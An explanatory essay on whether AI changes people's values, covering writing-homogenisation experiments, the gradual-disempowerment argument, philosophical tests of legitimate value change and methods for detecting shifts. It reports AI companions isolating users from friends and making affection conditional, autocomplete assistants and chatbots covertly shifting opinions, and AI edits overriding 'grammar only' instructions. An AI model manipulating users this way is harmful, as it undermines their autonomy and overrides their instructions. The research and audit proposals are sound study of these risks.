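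The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. The data also can't show much about values, because someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may be discussing it elsewhere.

### Does AI make writing more alike?

Experiments on writing provide more direct human data, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several earlier ones. Padmakumar and He found that writing with an AI made different people's argumentative essays less diverse. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. A mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. A shared assistant may make each person easier to understand while making the population's language less varied, so variety can shrink without anyone making a bad choice.

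AI can also change what an essay argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. These heavy users' essays were unusually similar in meaning, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI. But people chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may have been those who had no strong opinion to begin with.

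The researchers avoided that problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays on self-driving cars written before ChatGPT's release. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the same essays and feedback to three AI models. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the AI revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction. Some AI revisions changed the essay's conclusion, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. This is good evidence that AI editing moves different essays in a common direction, though a student might have rejected some of the changes.

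However, one experiment found that access to AI did not make students' essays more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed some of 211 American undergraduates to use AI while they learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay on it. The essays' average similarity was 0.788 without AI, and access to AI changed it by only 0.003. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the essays of students who had been allowed to use it were again no more alike.

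The way students used the AI may matter more than how open-ended the task was. Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essays leave room for many good answers, but a question about money and happiness does too. Most of the students who used the AI asked for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also suggests that the effect depends on how AI is used. Across 6,875 essays, AI made some features more alike and others, such as the range of perspectives, more varied. Depth of argument was one of the features that became more alike, but it became more varied when the AI was given more specific instructions.

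People with different values can submit similar essays. Someone might submit a neutral essay on money, for example, and still hold a firm opinion about it. But other people see only the essay, and they learn partly from such writing what those around them care about. If AI removed strong opinions from much of what people publish, readers could come to think that hardly anyone held them.

An institution's standards can also change before its members' values do. A detection tool classified 21% of reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers and found that the AI reviews put less weight on clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or scale it up. The AI reviews also gave scores about a point higher. If such reviews influence which papers get in, researchers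 will have a reason to care about different things.

### A culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more that people will lose control of how values change than that values will stop changing. The paper treats culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, people have had to invent all of these, pass them on and keep them going. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them, while harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined.

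This safeguard was never strong, as the long history of harmful ideologies shows, but AI could weaken it. If AI systems write stories, recommend them and increasingly read them too, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whatever its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because models could reproduce it easily.

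In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence, much as many Indigenous artists in North America produce remarkable work within states that their cultures do little to shape. In the more extreme outcome, culture changes too fast for people to understand and no longer benefits them.

They expect AI to speed up cultural change, while Tomašev and colleagues' model predicts that assistants will slow people down. Both could happen. In the formula for Maria's gap, faster change raises v and a more influential assistant raises α, so the two together would leave her further behind than either alone. But if the culture were moving in a direction that served machines better than people, falling behind might be safer.

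These effects would also reach people who never use AI. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe how a relative who becomes very certain of some political claims after talking to an AI could lower a whole family's standards for checking facts. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they present an argument without measurements.

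Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice change, argue about it and organise against it, so a trend may stall or reverse. The restrictions on AI in New York's schools are one example. Kulveit and colleagues do acknowledge that people guide culture through criticism, education and moderation, and that societies learn to cope with new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation. But they worry that faster cultural change would leave societies less time to learn.

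They also doubt that one institution can safely correct another. A government could regulate harmful AI-made culture to protect people, but doing so would give it more power over what they see and think. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or improve matters.

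## When is a change in values legitimate?

A society that wants to resist harmful changes in its values needs a way to tell them from acceptable ones. A change in a person's values might be legitimate because they agreed to it beforehand, because they are glad of it afterwards, because it came about fairly, or because it left them better off. Each test gives the wrong answer in some cases. Fairness is the best test of the four, since people who disagree about how to live can often agree about what counts as manipulation. But it doesn't settle whose judgement should count when someone's earlier and later selves disagree, and it is hard to apply to children.

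### The Value Change Problem

The researcher Nora Ammann named the issue in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays. She argues from three premises: human values can change, only some changes are legitimate, and AI is increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same argument.

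Ammann's main reason for the first premise is that people keep meeting things they have never thought about. Nobody can have a view on artificial wombs before the idea occurs to them. When it does, they have to extend or revise their values, and could do so in more than one way.

Whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where an elected government can be legitimate even if its policies are bad. Her example is two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that his friend hears something in jazz that he is missing, so he listens for weeks until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, any objection to Elsa's case must be to how she acquired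 it.

Ammann's test is self-determination, which is how far the person drove the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting with the cult, but she had little control after that. A third person, Finley, watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz after a few weeks of videos. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system largely to make money, and such systems can be hard to stop using. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most people who talk to a chatbot every evening are probably in a similar position.

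Ammann also concludes that AI shouldn't block legitimate change. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. An assistant that kept everyone's values fixed would take that ability away, even if it never manipulated anyone.

### When a simple measure replaces a rich value

AI could block legitimate change without anyone intending it to. Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. The collapse begins with attention, because people notice what they care about. A student who values learning might notice a book that isn't on the syllabus or an odd remark in a lecture. If she starts judging her learning by her average grade, she will pay more attention to what raises it and less to everything else.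 She will then find it harder to discover what the grade leaves out, because she would have learned that from the things she no longer notices.

An AI can pursue a measure more thoroughly than a person would. In one of Ammann's examples, someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that scores applications by fixed criteria will pass over that candidate, so the company will never discover its mistake.

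The same thing could happen with friendship. Suppose an app asks people to rate their mood after each social contact and recommends more of whatever scored well. An evening with an AI companion might score 8, and an evening helping a friend through a divorce might score 3. Both scores could be accurate, but someone who went by them would gradually stop thinking of evenings like the second as worthwhile.

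Measures can also widen attention, as when a step counter makes someone realise how little they walk. Ammann accepts that putting a value into explicit terms doesn't always narrow it. She relies on examples rather than experiments with AI, so her argument explains how values could shrink but not how often they do.

### One case and four tests

Suppose a man called Leo moves to a new city and starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. He misses his close friends and hopes to make new ones. Two years later, he no longer wants close friends.

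Leo is invented, but *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI, suggests how such a change could begin. A companion that is always available and focuses on the user's needs may make the compromise and mutual care of human relationships feel less worthwhile. Some participants also described spending more and more time with their companions and less with their friends.

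| Test | The change is legitimate if | Verdict on Leo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval beforehand | He would have agreed to it at the start | Illegitimate |
| Approval afterwards | He is glad of it now | Legitimate, if he is content |
| Fair process | He could steer it, and nobody manipulated him | Depends on how the companion behaved |
| Good outcome | His life is better for it | Depends on what makes a life good |

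### Would he have agreed?

Leo agreed to try an app, but he never agreed to stop wanting friends and would have refused if asked. This seems a good reason to object to what happened, but requiring advance agreement would also rule out many changes for the better. For example, a man who despises foreigners would not agree in advance to become fond of them.

The test also assumes that people can know what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they cannot know this before what she calls a transformative experience, which teaches them something they could learn in no other way and changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent.

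The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that several philosophers think she exaggerates. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks that people with enough imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Similarly, Leo could have asked long-term users about their experiences.

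Sarah Moss explains why that might not have been enough. Suppose half of all mothers say childbirth was miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't apply the 50% figure to herself. Similarly, Leo might have read that few users lose interest in their friends, without knowing whether this was true of lonely people who had just moved.

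There may not even have been a moment to ask Leo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that love can transform people without any single step being transformative. A smile, a coffee or a dinner with someone doesn't change a person's life, but decades together do. Leo likewise chose each of his conversations, and none of them made much difference by itself.

A person can agree to every step of a change in their values without agreeing to the result. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He might accept for the good he could do with the money. But he would then be slightly more willing to take the next pill, and after enough pills he could become someone the original Gandhi would have done almost anything to stop.

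### Is he glad now?

Leo now says that close friendships were always more trouble than they were worth. The change in his values was legitimate if his own opinion is the only test.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information and time to think clearly. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way, as Leo probably would have been if he had kept his friends.

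A more serious problem is that a change in values can itself cause people to approve of it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a version of an example by Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but there will be no such risk if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one, but that is a poor reason to conceive now.

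In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes another way contentment can mislead. Like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, some people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Elster calls the results adaptive preferences. If Leo failed to make friends in his new city and then concluded that he had never needed any, his contentment may rest on an adaptive preference. The comparison with the fox fits less well if people kept inviting him out and he stopped answering.

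Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country has learned something, and that preference should survive a chance to move back to the city. A preference that had only adapted to circumstances would tend to reverse if the circumstances were reversed. One test, then, would be to give Leo a real opportunity to make friends and see whether he wanted to take it. The result would not be conclusive, because after two years he might be out of practice and mistake finding company difficult for not wanting it. Adapting can also be wise. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess may have made a good life for herself, even if she would run again if she could.

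Leo's companion may also have influenced how he sees himself. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form their self-image partly from what others tell them. An AI companion could influence it in the same way. If Leo's companion has told him for two years that he is a natural loner, his statement that he never needed friends is weak evidence that the change suited him.

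### Weighing past and future selves

Requiring approval both before and after a change would protect Leo, but Pettigrew shows that a change can pass both tests and still leave someone much worse off. He imagines a person who slightly prefers becoming a parent to remaining child-free, and would still slightly prefer it after adopting a child. But adopting would make them value their life far less overall. The decision seems bad even though they would approve of it both before and after.

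Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who live at different times. When one of them makes a decision, it acts on behalf of the whole group, much as a government acts for citizens with different values. Each possible life therefore gets a score:

(weight of present self × its value for that life) + (weight of future self × its value for that life).

Pettigrew illustrates this with two people deciding whether to adopt. Each gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self, so the weights are ¾ and ¼:

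| | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of child-free life now | 12 | 120 |
| Value of life as a parent now | 8 | 128 |
| Value of life as a parent after adopting | 128 | 12 |
| Score for adopting | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 |
| Score for staying child-free | 12 | 120 |

Neither person's values would change if they stayed child-free, so those scores stay at 12 and 120. The calculation favours adoption only for the first person. Pettigrew counts a nudge as legitimate if the scores favour it both before and after, using whatever weights the person gives their selves at each time.

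Now suppose Leo at first rates a life with close friends 10 and a life with only his companion 4, but after two years rates the companion life 16. With Pettigrew's weights, the companion life beforehand scores ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 16 = 7, which is less than the 10 for a life with friends. Afterwards, if Leo gives his new present self the larger weight, the companion life scores ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 16 = 13. The change fails because his earlier self would not have approved it, even after taking his later self into account.

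This is more balanced than letting either self decide alone, but enough later happiness can outweigh any objection. If Leo came to rate the companion life 40, it would score 13 beforehand and pass. Pettigrew accepts the same result for the happy parent, whom the government could legitimately nudge to adopt, although he first presented a similar nudge as a problem for Thaler and Sunstein. A company could pass the same way by making its users happy enough. High later ratings also made the nudging look worthwhile in Carroll and colleagues' earlier example of an app that draws someone away from friends.

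In Pettigrew's account, a person need give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and may owe extra weight to one who made sacrifices for them. But people rarely say how much weight they give their future selves, and many have never decided. The method also requires a common scale, so that Leo's 16 after two years means four times as much as his 4 at the start. It is unclear how anyone could check that.

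### Was the process fair?

To apply Ammann's test, we need to know what happened during the two years. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that some AI companions said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love conditional on the user's investment. Some also claimed that the user's family or friends would not understand, or did not deserve the user's trust. A human partner who behaved like that would be isolating Leo. If his companion did this, the process was unfair, whatever he thinks of the result.

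Sharma and colleagues used a version of this test when they had Claude look for distorted value judgements in conversations. Their instructions excluded "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on the AI's view and feels that the new position represents their own values. They also excluded cases where the AI helped people express values they already held, or where correcting the facts naturally led someone to a different judgement. These distinctions are sensible, but feeling that a view is one's own is a form of approval after the change, and Elsa may feel that way about jazz.

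*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether developers should have an AI follow changes in a user's moral preferences. The paper suggests giving more weight to preferences formed by deliberating over all the relevant information. If someone's answers changed because they had started to ignore some of that information, it might be better for the AI not to follow the new answers.

A fair process that ends badly is harder to judge. Suppose Leo's companion never criticised his friends and even encouraged him to call them. He could have deleted the app any evening, but he didn't because its company was pleasant and undemanding. This would probably pass Ammann's test, or at least do no worse than Finley's videos, even though the freedom to stop is of little use to someone who is gradually losing the wish to stop.

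The test can also reject changes that most people would welcome. Antidepressants can change what matters to a patient without any reflection, although the patient can at least consent to treatment and stop it. Someone may also choose a residential clinic for addiction because it makes backing out difficult. Ammann accepts that her standard would normally forbid even some appealing changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She thinks that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.

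### Is he better off?

The remaining test is whether Leo's new life is a good one, regardless of how he came to it. The answer depends partly on whether an AI can be a friend. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that it cannot. Munn and Weijers (2023) find no good objection in principle to friendship between humans and AI, though they accept there may be practical reasons to worry about it becoming widespread. If Munn and Weijers are right, Leo may have exchanged one kind of friendship for another.

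Anyone who judges the outcome therefore has to take a side on the question Leo has changed his mind about. That might be harmless between friends, but it gives a great deal of power to a government or company that decides which lives are good and steers people towards them.

Still, outcomes must matter to some extent, particularly because the change affects other people besides Leo. His old friends have lost someone who used to listen to them and help. All the other tests cover only the change's relation to Leo, so they would leave out this loss even if he had agreed to everything and never regretted it.

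A reasonable compromise is to judge a change in values mainly by the process that produced it, and to treat a bad outcome as a reason to examine that process more closely. If many users of one AI companion lost interest in their friends, that would be a reason to investigate how it influenced them, even if they all said they were happy.

### Should core values ever change?

Some critics reject Ammann's starting point. They think what people value for its own sake should never change, only the means of getting it. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest when the box is empty, but will still want chocolates. On this view, Leo has either found a better way of getting something he always wanted, such as comfort, or lost something he had every reason to protect.

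The view has some appeal. A mother who loves her daughter would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the child, even if it also made her happy to be indifferent. The view also fits standard decision theory, which usually treats a person's basic goals as fixed and allows only their beliefs to change.

The fixed goals are hard to find. Someone who prefers roller coasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only their body has changed. But Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, doubts that any such constant explains why someone who didn't want a child comes to care about one above almost everything else. Ammann objects that a vague goal, such as happiness, could explain any change, so it can't be used to predict what people will do. It would also be dangerous to fix people's core values before they knew what those were.

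### Which self has to agree?

A more damaging objection is that "self-determination" assumes each person has a single self. Many accounts of autonomy require people to endorse their values on reflection, but Pettigrew points out that whether they do depends on when they reflect. If people only have to endorse a value while they hold it, an addict may count as autonomous, but if they have to endorse it before they hold it, many happy parents do not count as autonomous.

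Some philosophers appeal to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Leo might have wanted to be someone who cares about friends, even on evenings when he couldn't face seeing them. But these preferences can change along with the others, and he may now be glad not to need anyone.

The conflict becomes practical if the earlier self tries to bind the later one. Suppose Leo had set the app at the start to allow only an hour a day. Two years later he wants more, and the limit frustrates him. It protects his earlier self's autonomy at the expense of his present self's.

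Ammann's test can't determine which of them is right. It may not need to, if its purpose is to keep either of them from settling the question permanently. If Leo could change a limit after a week's delay, he would have time to reconsider without being bound for life. But someone still has to choose the length of the delay, and a longer delay favours the earlier self.

### Children have no earlier self to consult

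All of this assumes that the person had values before the change. A girl who has had an AI companion since she was four may never have wanted close friends. Nobody can ask whether she would have approved beforehand, and if she approved at 18, she would be judging by values the companion helped to form.

Pettigrew thinks that when adults haven't yet decided what they want, it can be legitimate to nudge them towards goals they would have set for themselves if they had considered the matter. If there is no fact about what they would have chosen, he objects to a government choosing for them, because this gives too much power over people's aims to an institution that already has a great deal of power over their lives. He objects to party propaganda in schools for the same reason. He suggests that the objection may also apply to other very powerful actors, which could include a company whose tutor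 teaches millions of children.

But adults can't avoid shaping children's values. If parents tried to leave their daughter's values entirely to her, her classmates and whatever she saw on her phone would shape them instead. Ammann acknowledges that she still needs to test her account on parenting and education.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Adults may teach children values, but should leave them able to question those values and choose differently later. By this standard, an AI tutor could teach kindness and explain the reasons for it, but should not discourage a child from listening to anyone else. The standard is incomplete because every upbringing closes off some futures. A child who spends ten years learning the violin is unlikely to also become an Olympic gymnast, so someone has to judge which futures matter enough to keep open.

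### What metaethics adds

The four tests don't settle whether Leo's new values could be mistaken. That is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and close friendship is valuable in itself, Leo has made an error, however content he is. On this view, a change in values can also be a discovery. When people came to see slavery as wrong, they learned something that had been true all along. An AI could in principle help people make more such discoveries.

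An obvious objection is that people have no agreed way to check who is right about values. Leo could say he has discovered that friendship is overrated, and his old friends could say he has forgotten its value. Realists' best reply is that people face the same difficulty in other subjects and deal with it by arguing, gathering evidence and listening to critics. Realism would then support a fair process, because manipulation is a poor way to find the truth. But that support would not be unconditional, because someone who was sure they knew the moral truth might think it acceptable to manipulate others into believing it.

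Other philosophers think that values ultimately depend on people's attitudes. This view faces a problem because a change in attitudes may also change the standard for judging that change. Leo has lost something important according to his earlier attitudes, but very little according to his present ones. If there is no further standard for choosing between these attitudes, it is hard to say that he went wrong, or that a whole society could.

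The best answer is that people's attitudes rarely all change at once. Leo may no longer care about close friends but still hate being deceived. If he learned that his companion had criticized his friends to keep him paying, his own dislike of deception would give him a reason to distrust his new preferences. Defenders of this view can also appeal to what people would value if they were fully informed and had thought everything through. But people who start with different values might reach different conclusions however long they reflected, and Ammann herself doubts that there is always a single "ideal" version of a person. And if an AI slowly changed everything Leo cared about, including his dislike of deception, he might have no attitude left that would lead him to object.

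John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, sets the metaphysical question aside and argues that values are never fully settled. People keep disputing what each value means and how to rank it against others, and a war, a pandemic or a new technology can upset any balance they reach. Technology does this partly by making some versions of a value easier to achieve. If AI helped less skilled workers most, equality of opportunity might seem more attainable and so more attractive. If AI later replaced most workers, people might turn to equality of outcome instead.

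So people probably should not try to preserve today's values exactly. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, argues that researchers should instead study the future of values systematically. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, describes new values emerging with new technology. For instance, people began to value explainability because machine learning systems were so hard to understand. His account is pragmatist, meaning that people can judge values by how well they help them deal with the problems they face. Leo's new outlook helps him deal with lonely evenings, but it may help less when he needs someone to collect him from hospital.

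Values always change, but some causes of change are unacceptable, just as theft is wrong even though people's savings go up and down. Danaher allows that technology could move people towards ideal values or away from them, if such values exist. Even someone who doubts that ideal values exist can object to a companion that turned Leo against his friends, because he never had a fair chance to decide whether he wanted to lose them.

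## Can people see their values changing?

Before people can object to a change in their values, they have to notice it, work out that AI caused it, and decide that it matters. They can do one of these without the others. Someone might realise that they care less about tradition than they did at 30 and put it down to age. Someone else might read that chatbots influence people without suspecting that one has influenced them. And if a trial showed that a chatbot lowers the importance people place on tradition by 0.01 points, few people would have reason to care.

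Individuals are bad at noticing changes in their own values. In several experiments where an AI shifted people's opinions, most of those people didn't realise it. Societies have an advantage because surveys record people's past answers, but a slow change could take more than ten years to show up reliably, and its cause might still be unclear.

### Opinions that moved as people typed

Some of the clearest evidence comes from writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to either favour or criticise social media.

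On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. But those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations.

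Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the slant thought the suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed did. About 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had affected their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who had worked on the earlier study) and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position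 than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. The list had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

The other experiment measured change more directly, because the researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change. Most people who had seen the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

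The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. These experiments measured opinions on single issues soon after participants wrote, so they don't show that anyone's values changed or that the shifts lasted.

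### Warnings work better against an open argument

Warnings did help in another setting. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% and did not clearly reduce trust in AI generally.

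Perhaps warnings work better when people can tell which ideas to resist. In a debate, it's obvious which sentences come from the other side, but a phrase that appears halfway through a person's own sentence is harder for them to separate from their own thinking. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different topics and warnings.

Telling people which way the chatbot would argue helped no more than the general warning. So the warnings may have made people more guarded without helping them notice how their opinions were changing. Being more guarded could protect Maria in her next conversation, but it wouldn't tell her whether the past two years of conversations had changed her.

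### Why liking an AI is a poor guide to its influence

An AI's influence on someone is the difference between what they think now and what they would have thought without it. People can't observe what they would have thought, so when researchers ask them about an AI, they will tend to judge what they can observe, such as whether it was pleasant and useful. Teng and colleagues' participants liked a persuasive chatbot about as much as a neutral one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the AI did not predict whose priorities shifted.

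*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar result for AI that adapts to its users. People moved their rankings closer to the AI's but did not rate it better or worse. However, they said they felt more influenced when the AI used context about them. Asking about influence directly may therefore work better than asking about trust.

People often misjudge which source influenced them more. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants judged products after seeing customer reviews and an AI summary, then ranked the two by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their judgement more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases and identified the more influential source in about two-thirds. The analysis was exploratory and covered only shopping decisions.

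An experiment found that people can sense a chatbot's bias without trusting it less. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. These users trusted the chatbot as much as the others did, but rated it about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale. A difference that small can be detected in the average of a large group, but not by a user looking at their own rating.

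Their opinions on basic income moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The main reasons seem to be that the subject seldom came up and that a passing mention persuades less than a full discussion. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The small effect is reassuring about hidden campaigns on a single policy but less so about values, because an AI could give slightly more space to achievement than to relationships in almost any conversation about work, money or family.

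### Remembering what one used to think

Maria could try comparing her views with what she remembers believing five years ago. The trouble is that people partly reconstruct their old opinions from their present ones. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and selected 128 with firm opinions. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a text for or against it, gave their opinion again, and tried to recall their original answer. On the nine-point scale below, 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view:

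| Text they read | Original answer | Answer after reading | Original answer as remembered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with them | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Disagreed with them | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |

Students who read the opposing text changed their opinions by 1.79 points but remembered a change of only 0.44. Some of this gap is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen students with strong opinions. Comparing the two groups largely removes that problem, because the researchers assigned the texts at random. After reading, the groups' opinions were 1.54 points apart, and their memories of their original opinions were 1.10 points apart. So about 70% of the difference in their current opinions also appeared in their remembered ones. In a repeat with 117 other students, the figure was about 57%.

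The 2023 writing experiment showed a slight sign of the same effect. After the writing task, the researchers asked people what they had thought of social media before it, and the assistant had shifted even those answers by 0.14 standard deviations.

Wolfe and Williams describe a theory by Ross that explains such errors by suggesting that people work backwards from their present view, using their idea of how stable they are. If that is right, values may be especially easy to misremember, because people think of them as lasting. Still, *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of working from home, found that people had a fair sense of whether their productivity and stress had risen or fallen, even though they misremembered the earlier levels.

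Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs during conversations with AI, such as asking the same question again in different words or becoming more certain without new evidence. Saving dated answers to a values questionnaire and retaking it later would be a better check on slow change. But this would show only that something had changed, because finding out why would require a control group, which one person can't provide.

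### What researchers can detect, and when

Researchers have four main ways to look for value change across a society:

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated population surveys | Shifts in the average or in an age group | Usually years | Survey organisations, which often publish it |
| Panels that follow the same people | Which people changed, and by how much | Months to decades | Research teams and data archives |
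| Randomised trials | Whether a particular AI caused a change | Usually days to months | Research teams, sometimes with a company |
| Company usage records | What people ask an AI and how it replies | Almost at once | Mostly the companies |

The World Values Survey has questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. Its data are free to use, but new data come out slowly. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and its data were last updated in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the two waves allow a rough comparison of values before and after its release. But a pandemic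 and a jump in prices also came between many of the interviews, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of AI.

Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals have started to change faster. As Boukes describes in *World Value Survey*, the Dutch part of the survey includes people who took part in 2012, 2020 and 2026, twice before chatbots became common and once after. But if AI changed values mainly through schooling, a panel of people who had already left school would miss the change however long it ran, so researchers would have to keep adding school-leavers.

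Usage records are detailed and quick to collect, but they show what people type, not what they care about. Sharma and colleagues, for example, could see people leaving moral judgements to Claude, but not whether those people's values later changed. Companies also decide which records to share, so outsiders can't easily repeat analyses such as the Anthropic one that Velez and colleagues cite. It found that about 0.51% of 250,000 American conversations from one week in September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

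They can test the AI itself, though. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so independent auditors could regularly send the chatbot the same questions and look for answers that become more one-sided. Such an audit could give a warning long before people's values changed. It would not show whether the replies affected people, and it might miss a slant that was there from the start.

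### How large a change has to be

The earlier example of AI schooling gave a shift of 0.064 points in the adult average after ten years. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 adults at the start and another 2,000 ten years later, and that people's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance alone makes the difference between two such surveys vary, with a standard error of

√(1/2000 + 1/2000) ≈ 0.032.

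The shift is about twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But that makes finding it a coin toss, because chance is as likely to push the measured shift below the true one as above it. If the true shift keeps growing at the same rate, the odds improve slowly:

| Years since the change | True shift | Shift divided by standard error | Chance of detecting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
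| 5 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.064 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 15 | 0.096 | 3.0 | 86% |
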